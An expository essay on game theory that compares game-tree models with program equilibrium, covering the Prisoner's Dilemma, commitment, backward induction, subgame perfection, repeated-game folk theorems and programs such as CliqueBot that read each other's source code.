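# Game trees and program equilibrium: two models of agents whose code can be read

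## Games, equilibrium and readable code: the background

Game theory is the branch of applied mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. It became a field of its own with a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and researchers have since applied it to price competition, arms races, auctions, road traffic and animal behaviour. Its standard models leave out how a player reaches a decision. The theorist writes down what each player can do and what each outcome is worth to each of them, then works out what sensible players would do. This is a fair simplification for people, who cannot directly inspect a rival's reasoning. But a program can receive the complete text of another program before it acts, and companies and governments publish some of the rules by which they operate.

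Agents whose code can be read can be modeled with a game tree, which describes their place in a sequence of moves, or with a program game, which describes the programs they run. The two models can give different answers for the same agents, which raises the questions of why they differ and which answer to believe.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the work on readable agents uses the same example. Two *players*, Row and Column, each choose one of two *actions*, cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each outcome gives each player a *payoff*, a number that measures how much that player values the outcome. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

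| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom can confess or stay silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the prisoners to make it easier to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a less familiar story that fits the numbers better. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's. Each can keep their cap or hand it over. Say that each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. Whoever hands over a cap then loses 1, and the other person gains 3. If they swap, each gains 2, and if both keep their caps, nothing changes.

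If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Row gets 1 more by defecting in either case. An action *strictly dominates* another when it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do, so defection strictly dominates cooperation for Row and, by symmetry, for Column. Both therefore defect and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

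According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs. They don't have to guess the other's character or assume that the other is rational. The players don't have to be selfish either. The payoffs stand for whatever a player cares about, so two charities with different causes could face the same table. The numbers vary from author to author. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a defector gains 1 and the other player loses 2, whereas here the other player loses 3. Dominance depends only on the order of the payoffs, with the lone defector doing best, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and then the lone cooperator.

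The argument for defection assumes that nothing Row does can change Column's choice. Row therefore compares 2 with 3 in the left-hand column of the table and −1 with 0 in the right-hand one, but never compares the 2 of mutual cooperation with the 0 of mutual defection. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, makes the condition explicit by stating that defection dominates in a single round if the players are opaque to each other. If Column's choice depends on how Row decides, comparisons within a column no longer settle which choice is better for Row.

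### Equilibrium, mixed strategies and the minmax value

In most games no action dominates, so theorists need a more general test. The usual one is the *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. If both players in the table cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches drops from 0 to −1. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium.

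In an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching alone. Two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma would both gain if they switched together, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Flood and Dresher apparently thought the game was a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. The definition also doesn't specify what the players choose between. They choose actions here but whole programs in a program game, where outcomes that are not equilibria here can become equilibria.

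Players may also leave their action to chance. A footballer who always shoots penalties to the left is easy to stop, and does better by varying the side unpredictably. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action, and the player then cares about the average payoff, weighted by those probabilities. Let Row cooperate with probability *p* and Column, independently, with probability *q*. Row's average payoff adds up the four cells of the table:

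2*pq* − *p*(1 − *q*) + 3(1 − *p*)*q* + 0 = 3*q* − *p*

As in the cap story, Row's cooperation lowers Row's payoff by 1, Column's raises it by 3, and the two effects add. Row controls only *p*, and the best *p* is 0 whatever *q* is, so randomising gives no way out of the dilemma. Tossing a coin to decide who defects would not help either, because each player would average 1, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Mixed strategies matter more in other games. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

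The *minmax value* is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Suppose Column wants to minimize Row's payoff, whatever its own payoff. For any *q* Column picks, Row's best reply is *p* = 0, which gives Row 3*q*. Column therefore picks *q* = 0, which leaves Row with 0. The minmax value of this game is thus 0 for each player, the same as the payoff from mutual defection. Row can get −1, the lowest payoff in the table, only by cooperating, which Column cannot force Row to do. No arrangement that gives Row less than 0 can be an equilibrium, because Row would do better by defecting.

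### Programs that take programs as input

A program is text, so other programs can take it as input, as a compiler does when it translates code into a form a machine can execute. A program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma can take its opponent's code as input in the same way. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write such players as short Python functions. Each function takes its opponent's source code as its only argument and returns C or D. The simplest, CooperateBot, ignores the argument and returns C, while DefectBot ignores it and returns D. One more line of code runs a match by passing each function the other's source and collecting the two outputs.

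More complex programs use the text they receive. A program can compare the opponent's text with another text character by character, run it and check the output, or search for a mathematical proof that it will return C. Each method leads to a different kind of cooperation, with different weaknesses.

Some of these programs also need their own text, if only to check whether the opponent is a copy. That looks impossible at first, because a program that contained a complete copy of itself, plus anything else, would have to be longer than itself. Critch and colleagues avoid the problem by attaching a copy of the source to each function as a label. But a program can also rebuild its own text from the inside, by a trick that works in plain English too:

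> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Carrying out this instruction produces the instruction itself, including the quotation marks. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general theorem in 1938, which implies that for anything a program can do with a program's text, some program does it with its own.

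Being able to read a program's code does not always make its behavior predictable. DefectBot is easy to predict, but Rice's theorem, from 1951, rules out any method that could take an arbitrary program and always tell correctly whether it will cooperate. Circularity is a further difficulty, because if each of two programs begins by running the other, neither finishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the puzzle in its pure form. Suppose Row's policy is to do the same as Column, and Column's policy is to do the opposite of Row. No pair of actions satisfies both. If both policies are to imitate, two pairs of actions satisfy them, and the policies don't determine which one results. This is a paradox for people who announce intentions, but for programs the outcome depends on the details of the code, and the match may never end. The entry adopts the philosopher Peter Danielson's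 view that a conditional strategy is "a deterministic algorithm defining a kind of player", rather than one more move that a player might make.

The idea of agents reading each other's code predates current AI. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), the economist Ken Binmore considered games between Turing machines (idealised computers) in the 1980s. Each machine had access to the other's Gödel number, a whole number that encodes the machine's entire description. Binmore nonetheless dismissed cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

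*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "program" for software, the weights of an AI model, company bylaws and constitutions. These are readable in different senses. Programmers write source code partly so that other programmers can follow it. A neural network's weights are exact numbers, adjusted by training, that determine how the network responds to an input. Whoever holds them can run the network or check whether two networks are identical. But the engineers who built the network often cannot follow its reasoning except, as Levine notes, through the text it produces while working on a problem. How much a reader can learn from weights is an empirical question. Anyone can understand bylaws, but an institution's staff may not obey them. The theorems of Critch and colleagues therefore assume that each institution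 can see the other's true operating procedures, which is a strong assumption.

### Commitment, and why it has to be visible

Suppose Column must act first, and Row promises to cooperate if Column does. Column gets 2 from cooperating if Row keeps the promise and −1 if Row breaks it. But once Column has cooperated, Row gets 3 for breaking the promise and only 2 for keeping it. Column can work this out in advance, so Column defects.

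Now suppose Row has signed a contract to forfeit 2 for breaking the promise. Breaking it then gives Row 3 − 2 = 1 and keeping it gives Row 2, so Row will keep it. If Column has read the contract, Column cooperates and both get 2. If Column doesn't know about the contract, Column makes the same calculation as before and defects, so the contract achieves nothing even though it is just as binding.

A *commitment* is an arrangement that removes a player's later freedom to choose otherwise. (A large enough penalty has the same effect in practice.) The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which described the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" and argued that it can be a source of strength. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000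 or else forfeit $5,000. At any price above $16,000, the buyer would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so the refusal to go higher is sincere. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Row's contract made both players better off, whereas this bet only moves money from the seller to the buyer. Both are commitments, and an agent that can commit to cooperation can usually commit to extortion too.

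Schelling insisted that the tactic gives up flexibility for nothing unless the other side can see and understand the commitment. Timing also matters. If the two sides bargain by post and each signs a binding demand before the other's letter arrives, they are stuck with incompatible positions and there is no sale. Commitments can also be undone, as the seller in the example could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Using an agent makes the commitment sturdier. Suppose a board of directors authorises someone to pay at most $16,000, the board cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows all of this. The agent then has fixed instructions that the other side can inspect, and so is close to being a program.

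People read one another's intentions imperfectly, from tone of voice and facial expression. When those cues are not enough, they turn to devices that take more effort, such as the contracts, treaties and audits that Levine lists. With readable code, the program can be both the commitment and the evidence for it, because the text Column reads also determines what Row will do. This holds only if the program Column reads is the one that runs, and if Row's owner cannot replace it afterwards.

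## The game-tree model: choices and payoffs fixed by position

In Schelling's house sale, the result depended on who signed first and what the other side had seen by then. A payoff table does not show either fact. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book introduced a fuller description, the *extensive form*, which theorists usually draw as a tree. The mathematician Harold Kuhn developed it in *Extensive Games* (1950) and a longer 1953 paper, and textbooks now teach his version.

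### What the tree contains

A game tree starts at one point, the root, and branches wherever a player has a decision to make. *Die konzeptionellen Grundlagen der Spieltheorie einst und jetzt* (Selten, 2001), an essay on how the foundations of game theory have changed, describes a small game in which one player hides a match in the left or right hand and the other guesses which. The guesser wins a euro from the hider if the guess is correct and pays the hider a euro if it is wrong. The root is a *node* that belongs to the hider, with one branch for each hand. Each branch leads to a node that belongs to the guesser, again with two branches. These lead to four end points, each with a payoff of 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

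The drawing doesn't yet show that the guesser can't see the match. An *information set* is a group of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart, and the guesser's two nodes form one. All the nodes in a set must have the same moves, because otherwise the player could use the available moves to tell them apart. Some nodes belong to no player. These are *chance moves*, such as the roll of a die, and each of their branches has a fixed probability.

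A *strategy* is a function that assigns a move to each of a player's information sets. The guesser has one information set and two strategies, "left" and "right". If the guesser could see which hand held the match, there would be two information sets and four strategies: always say left, always say right, name the empty hand, or name the hand with the match, which would win every time. The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of information sets. A player with two moves at each of ten information sets has 1,024 strategies.

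The definition of a game tree consists almost entirely of the players, the nodes and their owners, the probabilities at chance moves, the information sets and the payoffs. It does not include a player's code. Two agents at the same information set face the same choice, whatever they are made of and however they think, so the tree is the same whether the guesser is a child or a program whose source is public. A theorist who believes that some trait of a player matters has to represent it in the tree as a payoff, a move or something that somebody observes.

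In a finite game tree, the players' strategies and the outcomes of any chance moves together determine a single path to a single end point. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2005), in *Trees and Extensive Forms*, treat this as a condition that a game must meet if players are to evaluate their strategies. They show that it can fail in continuous time, where some combinations of strategies lead to no definite outcome. The puzzle in which Row does the same as Column and Column does the opposite of Row cannot arise in a finite tree, because a player's strategy can depend only on what that player has observed, and two players cannot each observe the other's move before making their own.

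### Memory and randomisation

A player in a game tree can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player draws one complete strategy at random before the game starts and follows it to the end. With a *behavior strategy*, the player randomises afresh at each information set. A poker player could toss coins at home to choose among several complete instruction books, or could toss a coin at the table for each decision.

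The two methods can give different results if the player forgets things. Suppose someone chooses left or right, forgets which, and then chooses left or right again. With a mixed strategy, the player can draw "left, left" half the time and "right, right" the other half, so the two choices always match. No behavior strategy can do this. Let *p* be the probability of left at the first choice and *q* the probability of left at the second. Two lefts must occur half the time, so *pq* = 1/2, which requires *p* and *q* both to be at least 1/2. Two rights must also occur half the time, so (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1/2, which requires both to be at most 1/2. Both must then equal 1/2, but that makes *pq* equal to 1/4.

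A player has *perfect recall* if they never forget their own earlier moves or anything they once knew. The glossary of *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) notes that this is weaker than perfect information, under which players also know everything the others have done. A poker player with a good memory has perfect recall but not perfect information.

By Kuhn's theorem, from the 1953 paper, every mixed strategy in a finite tree with perfect recall has an equivalent behavior strategy, and every behavior strategy has an equivalent mixed one. Two strategies are equivalent if they lead to each end point with the same probability, whatever the other players do. A mixed strategy is converted one information set at a time. Among the strategies in the mixture that could have led to that set, the probability of a move is the share of the total weight on strategies that choose it. In the example,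 a player who remembers the first choice has separate information sets after left and after right, and so can toss a coin at the start and then repeat the first move.

The theorem lets theorists study a complicated game one position at a time. Its condition seems easy to meet for people who can take notes, but a program run twice with no memory of the first run may not meet it.

### Solving a tree from the end

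A town has one bakery, Incumbent, and a second baker, Entrant, is thinking of opening another. Entrant moves first. If Entrant opens, Incumbent either accommodates by sharing the market or fights by starting a price war that loses money for both.

| Entrant's move | Incumbent's reply | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | none | 0 | 4 |
| Enter | Accommodate | 2 | 2 |
| Enter | Fight | −1 | −1 |

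*Backward induction* solves such a tree by starting with the last decisions and working back. After entry, Incumbent gets 2 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so Incumbent accommodates. Entrant can predict this, so it compares 2 for entering with 0 for staying out. Entrant therefore enters, and each player gets 2.

The same procedure works on any finite tree with perfect information. It starts at the nodes where the last decisions are made, marks the best move for the owner of each, and assigns the resulting payoffs to that node. It then moves back one step and repeats until it reaches the root. Selten points out that the answer is unique if no player has the same payoff at two different end points. According to *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021), the time the procedure takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. The tree for chess is still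 far too large for the procedure to be practical.

*Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) has a slightly longer example, in which the first player, here called Ann, moves twice. Ann can stop, which gives her 2 and the second player, Ben, nothing, or she can continue. If she continues, Ben can end the game with 3 for Ann and 1 for himself, or hand the move back to her. Ann then chooses between an outcome that gives her 1 and Ben 2, and one that gives both of them 0. At this last node Ann would take the 1. Ben would therefore hand the move back, because he gets 2 that way and only 1 by ending the game. Since continuing would bring Ann only 1, she stops at once for 2.

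Ann's strategy has to include her choice at the last node, even though she stops and never gets there. "Stop, then take the 1" and "stop, then take the zeros" are different strategies that lead to the same outcome. The difference matters because Ben's choice in the middle depends on what Ann would do at the end, and whether Ann should stop depends on what Ben would do.

Both players would prefer the outcome with 3 for Ann and 1 for Ben to the one they get. Ann's threat to choose the zeros is not credible, because she would give up a payoff of 1 by carrying it out. If she could bind herself in advance to choosing them, Ben would end the game and she would get 3. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach add moves to the tree that let a player make such a commitment.

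### Threats that nobody would carry out

Now write the bakery game as a table of strategies. Incumbent's strategy is a reply to entry, chosen as if in advance.

| | Incumbent: accommodate if Entrant enters | Incumbent: fight if Entrant enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant enters** | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

The outcome of backward induction, "enter, accommodate", is a Nash equilibrium, but so is "stay out, fight". If Incumbent would fight, Entrant gets 0 by staying out and −1 by entering. If Entrant stays out, Incumbent gets 4 with either strategy, so it gains nothing by switching. Incumbent doesn't need to be certain to fight. If it fights with probability *f*, Entrant averages 2(1 − *f*) − *f* = 2 − 3*f* by entering, so any *f* of at least 2/3 is enough to keep Entrant out.

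The German economist Reinhard Selten argued in 1965 that equilibria of this kind are unreasonable. Incumbent's plan to fight satisfies Nash's conditions only because Incumbent never has to carry it out. If Entrant did open the shop, the price war would leave Incumbent 3 worse off than accommodation, and it would be too late to deter anyone. *Kidnapping model*, an extension of another of Selten's games, attributes the problem to Nash's conditions, which ignore the order of play.

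Selten's remedy was to apply Nash's test to parts of the tree as well as the whole. A *subgame* is a part of the tree that forms a game of its own. It starts at a single node that the player moving there can identify, includes everything that follows, and does not cut through any information set. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The bakery game has two subgames, the whole tree and the part that starts after entry. In the second, only Incumbent has a decision left, and it does better by accommodating than by fighting. "Enter, accommodate" is therefore subgame-perfect, and "stay out, fight" is not.

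Osborne gives two reasons for siding with Selten, each based on a different account of how players form their beliefs. In the first, players learn from experience. If Entrant always stays out, it never learns how Incumbent would respond to entry. But if entrants occasionally enter by mistake, and incumbents then do what is best for themselves, entrants will learn that incumbents accommodate. In the second, Entrant has no experience but reaches the same conclusion by reasoning about what a rational Incumbent would do.

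A real bakery might well fight to scare off the next newcomer. The model can represent this only if the theorist draws a bigger tree that includes the next newcomer. In the tree as drawn, the payoffs already include everything Incumbent cares about.

### The case for leaving minds out

The game-tree model represents a contest between two agents without describing either of them, and those who use it regard this as its main advantage. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger describe non-cooperative game theory as the theory of games with complete rules. The tree fixes who can do what and when, and everything else is up to the players. No referee steers them toward a fair or efficient result. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger concede that such games are no more realistic than a perfect vacuum, but physicists learned about gravity by imagining one. Game theorists similarly use the tree to isolate what individual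 decisions lead to when nothing else intervenes.

A prediction that depends on less is also harder to upset. The match game shows how far this can go. A hider who favors one hand loses on average to a guesser who knows it. If the hider gives each hand a probability of 1/2, the average is 0 against a genius, a fool or a guesser who has read the hider's strategy in advance. According to Selten, protection against being seen through was central to the way von Neumann and Morgenstern understood mixed strategies. They reasoned that a convincing theory of games would be public, so any player could look up what it recommended to the opponent. (The protection does require that the guesser can read only the probabilities, and not how the coin landed.)

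The tree can still represent differences between players as differences in their payoffs. Suppose that a fraction *t* of incumbents enjoy price wars enough that fighting gives them a payoff of 3. A chance move at the root determines which kind of incumbent Entrant faces. Incumbent knows the result and Entrant doesn't, so Entrant's two nodes form one information set. The belligerent incumbents fight, because 3 is more than the 2 they would get by accommodating, and the rest accommodate. Entrant's expected payoff from entering is 2 − 3*t*, so it stays out if *t* is above 2/3. A threat to fight can therefore be credible if enough incumbents prefer to fight. Osborne credits this treatment of uncertainty about other players to John Harsanyi's work of 1967 and 1968.

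The reference entry *Game Theory* defines non-cooperative games as those that include no mechanism for making agreements binding. An agreement matters only if each party would want to keep it when the time comes. If a court would punish a breach, the theorist includes the penalty in the payoffs, as with the contract that reduced Row's payoff by 2 for breaking a promise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern described backward induction but rejected it, Selten reports, because it leaves profitable deals unmade. The second-to-last player could pay the last player to make a move that is worse for the last player but better for both after the payment. Ann and Ben wouldn't even need a payment. If Ben promised to end the game, Ann could continue and both would gain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that players would make such agreements outside the rules of the game. Selten, speaking for most later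 theorists, replies that if a game allows agreements outside its rules, nobody has described it in enough detail. Once the tree includes the offers, signatures and penalties, the analysis will show whether the players cooperate, so the theory no longer has to assume that they do.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the model can do without assumptions about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) works through a small tree in which backward reasoning again leaves both players worse off than they could have been. It observes that the first player's choice is not dominant, because it is best only given what that player believes about the second. How players form such beliefs depends partly on what sort of players they are. Likewise, in the bakery game, Entrant opens because Entrant expects Incumbent to prefer 2 to −1 when Incumbent's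 turn comes.

This assumption is very weak for a tree with two moves. It gets stronger as the tree gets longer, since players at the start must expect everyone after them to reason in the same way. Ben gets to choose only if Ann has continued, which the theory predicted she would not do, so he may doubt what it predicts about her next move. In this tree he should probably still trust it, because her last choice is between payoffs of 1 and 0, but whether he should is less obvious in a longer game. Selten adds that laboratory experiments have found many serious departures from the theory, and concludes that a theory of what rational players should do must be kept strictly separate from a theory of what people actually do.

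The claim that the model needs no psychology is strongest in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one move is best whatever the opponent does.

### Cooperation through repetition

The tree model can produce cooperation in the dilemma if the same players meet again. Suppose Row and Column play the game from the first section round after round, with the same payoffs each time and no fixed end, and each sees what the other did in earlier rounds.

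Players usually care less about later payoffs than about earlier ones. The *discount factor*, written *δ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A unit of payoff *n* rounds away is worth *δ*ⁿ today. The discount factor can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round.

Let both players follow the strategy of permanent retaliation: cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on defect forever. If neither defects, each gets 2 in every round, worth

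2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2 / (1 − *δ*)

A player who defects gets 3 in that round and 0 in every later round, for a total of 3. Cooperation is at least as good when 2 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 3, which means *δ* ≥ 1/3.

Incumbent's threat of a price war failed because Incumbent would not carry it out. Players would carry out the threat to retaliate, because after a defection each expects the other to defect in every later round, and the best reply to that is to defect. The strategies are therefore subgame-perfect.

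Under permanent retaliation, a single mistake ends cooperation forever. A milder rule answers a defection with one round of mutual defection and then returns to cooperation. The defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so the rule works only if 2*δ* ≥ 1, or *δ* ≥ 1/2. With two rounds of punishment, the threshold falls to about 0.37. Shorter punishments therefore work only if players care more about the future.

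Cooperation breaks down when both players know which round is last. Suppose they know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect whatever has happened before. In round 99 they know that nothing they do will change this, so they defect again, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Each player gets 0 in total, whereas steady cooperation would have brought each 200. Even if the players can make threats they would not carry out, every Nash equilibrium has both of them defecting in all 100 rounds. Otherwise, a player who cooperates in the last round in which anyone does could gain 1 by defecting there instead. The other player could not punish this, because the later rounds already bring 0, the minmax value.

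So whether cooperation can be an equilibrium depends on whether the players know which round is last, rather than on how many rounds there are. If the game continues after each round with probability 1/3, cooperation can be an equilibrium even though the game lasts only 1.5 rounds on average. It cannot be an equilibrium if the players know that the game will last exactly 100 rounds.

Repetition makes many other arrangements possible. The general result is the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it well before anyone published it. Suppose the players could average some combination of payoffs by following a schedule of actions, and that combination gives every player more than their minmax value. By the Nash version of the theorem, some Nash equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game produces that combination, provided *δ* is close enough to 1.

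The proof uses permanent retaliation. The players follow the schedule, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax value forever. A player who departs gains once and loses in every later round, so sufficiently patient players never depart. In some games the punishment also hurts the players who inflict it, so the threat to punish is as doubtful as the threat of a price war, and a subgame-perfect version of the theorem needs a more careful construction. This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the punishment is mutual defection.

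The minmax value in the dilemma is 0, so the theorem allows mutual cooperation at 2 each, but it also allows much less equal outcomes. Suppose Column cooperates in every round while Row cooperates only in every other one. Row averages 2.5 and Column 0.5. Column would prefer an equal arrangement, but departing from the schedule would trigger permanent retaliation and leave Column with 0 in every later round. If *δ* is at least about 0.77, neither player gains by departing. The theorem therefore shows that patient players can cooperate, but not that they will or how they will divide the gains. A theorem for program games gives a similar range of outcomes without repetition, because programs can respond to each other's code instead of to past play.

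### Two players who meet once

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no second round in which a player could retaliate. In its game tree, Row moves at the root and Column moves next. Column cannot see Row's move, so Column's two nodes form one information set, like the guesser's. Defection is dominant, meaning it gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both defect.

Letting Column see Row's move first doesn't lead to cooperation. Column now has two information sets and could adopt the strategy of copying Row's move. If Row believed Column would do this, Row would cooperate. But once Row has cooperated, Column does better by defecting, so the strategy fails for the same reason as Row's unsecured promise in the first section. Row therefore defects at the start.

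Knowing each other well doesn't help the players cooperate either, because the argument for defection doesn't depend on beliefs about the other player. Even if Row and Column can predict each other without error after thirty years of working together, or Row has read every line of Column's program, in the tree model Row learns only which column of the payoff table applies, and defects in both cases.

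## Program equilibrium: strategies that read each other

In a game tree, Column's action is settled before Row chooses, so reading Column's program only shows Row which column of the payoff table applies. But if Column's program also reads Row's, Column's action may depend on the program Row submits, and Row should take this into account when choosing one.

### From self-recognition to a general theory

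Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament of masked players who cannot recognise one another as individuals, but each player receives its opponent's program as data. He took the idea from Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads.

An obvious way to play is to simulate the opponent and pick the best reply. Two programs that do this would simulate each other forever, so Howard required every program to answer within a fixed time or number of steps. He also pointed out that a program can do well without predicting anything. His MIRROR program checks whether the opponent is a copy of itself, cooperates if it is, and defects if it isn't. Later authors call this program *CliqueBot*.

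Howard printed a BASIC program to show that a program can recognise itself. It has 37 lines: 18 instructions, the same 18 again as stored data, and a line that marks the end. It checks the first 18 lines of the other program against its stored data. It then checks the next 18 against the same data with the word "DATA" in front of each line, so one stored copy is enough to check both halves. Howard also calculated the scores for a tournament in which five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With his payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each MIRROR scores 13 and each defector scores 9.

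Just before his paper went to press, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had already proved the result and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 article. Ariel Rubinstein extended it to other two-player games in 1998. He showed that two programs can sustain any pair of actions, provided that each player has some action that would leave the other no better off than the agreed pair does. He also noted that "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" is an algorithm, unlike the circular rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates".

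Tennenholtz named and formally defined the concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), and proved a theorem that covers any number of players and allows them to randomise. He traced the idea to von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of a computer, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

### The program game

Start with a base game for two players, who have finite sets of actions and payoff functions *u*₁ and *u*₂. The program game gives each player a set of permitted programs, all of them texts in an agreed language. Row submits a program *p*₁ and Column submits *p*₂, neither having seen the other's. The computer then runs *p*₁ with *p*₂ as its input, which produces Row's action *p*₁(*p*₂), and runs *p*₂ with *p*₁ as its input, which produces Column's. A pair of programs thus leads to a pair of actions:

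(*p*₁, *p*₂) → (*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁))

The players receive the base game's payoffs for those actions. If a program outputs a mixed strategy, the computer draws an action from it.

A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs that forms a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could get more by submitting a different permitted program while the other player's program stays the same.

Each program responds to the other's text, not its action. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows why this matters with two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. The contradiction disappears if each advertisement must specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might print. For instance, a shop could promise to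 match the price printed in the other's advertisement, whatever the other shop ends up charging.

The definition also needs a rule for programs that never produce an action. Howard set a time limit. Tennenholtz used a language without loops, in which every program stops, and gave anyone who submitted a faulty program a payoff lower than any in the base game. Rubinstein assigned each player a default action. The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose both players submit a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its output, so neither program finishes. Both players get 0 if the default action is to defect and 2 if it is to cooperate. In the second case, neither can gain by switching programs, because the other's copying program would match whatever the new one did.

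### CliqueBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma

If the players can choose only CooperateBot, DefectBot or CliqueBot, the program game fits in a table, with the same payoffs as in the first section.

| | Column: CooperateBot | Column: DefectBot | Column: CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **Row: DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: CliqueBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

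When both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row switches to any other program, including one that isn't in the table, Column's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. Row then gets 0 by defecting, −1 by cooperating, or something in between by randomising. Since 0 is less than 2, Row doesn't switch, and neither does Column. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a game played only once.

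This is consistent with defection dominating cooperation in the base game, because the players are choosing programs, and changing one's own program can change the other's action. Row gets 2 from mutual cooperation and would get 3 by defecting while Column still cooperates. But if Column has submitted CliqueBot, Column cooperates only when Row's text is also CliqueBot, and a program with that text cooperates too, so no program gets Row the 3.

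In the program game, no program dominates. CliqueBot does at least as well as DefectBot against all three programs in the table, but someone could write a program that cooperates only with DefectBot. Against that program, DefectBot gets 3 and CliqueBot gets 0. Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, because no program can get more than 0 against one that always defects.

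Two copies of a program act for owners with opposed interests, each of whom would like to defect against a cooperator. One might still object that the copies are really one player, so the cooperation isn't between separate parties. Howard replied that the programs could compare only the subroutine each uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in everything else. He also described a pair of programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither recognises a copy of itself.

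### The folk theorem for programs

Tennenholtz's theorem has the same form as the folk theorem for repeated games. In any finite game, if a set of independent mixed strategies, one for each player, gives every player an average payoff of at least their minmax value, some program equilibrium produces those strategies. Conversely, the payoffs in any program equilibrium come from independent mixed strategies and are at least each player's minmax value.

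Each player submits a single program, and any randomising happens after the programs have read each other. The definition of the minmax value also assumes that the punishers randomise independently. Tennenholtz treats probabilities as exact, although a real computer would have to round them.

To prove the first half, let *s*(*j*) be the strategy that the agreement gives to player *j*. For each player *k*, choose strategies for the others that together hold *k* to the minmax value, and let *m*(*k*, *j*) be the part that player *j* plays in this punishment. Write all of these into a single program:

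> If some other player *k* has submitted a program that differs from this one, play *m*(*k*, my number). Otherwise play *s*(my number).

Everyone submits this text. The programs are identical, but each is given its own player's number, so the players can still take different actions. Because all the texts match, everyone plays their part of the agreement. If player *k* alone submits a different text, every other program detects the mismatch and plays its part in punishing *k*. Whatever *k*'s new program does, *k* then averages at most the minmax value. The agreement would have given *k* at least that much, so *k* has no reason to switch.

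With two players, the second half follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which says that each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least the minmax value. A player getting less could submit a program that ignores its input and plays that strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this program is DefectBot, which guarantees 0. With three or more players there may be no such strategy, but the result still holds in Tennenholtz's language, where programs can test only whether texts match. If a player's text matches nobody else's, the others' response is fixed, so the player can submit a program that plays the best reply to it.

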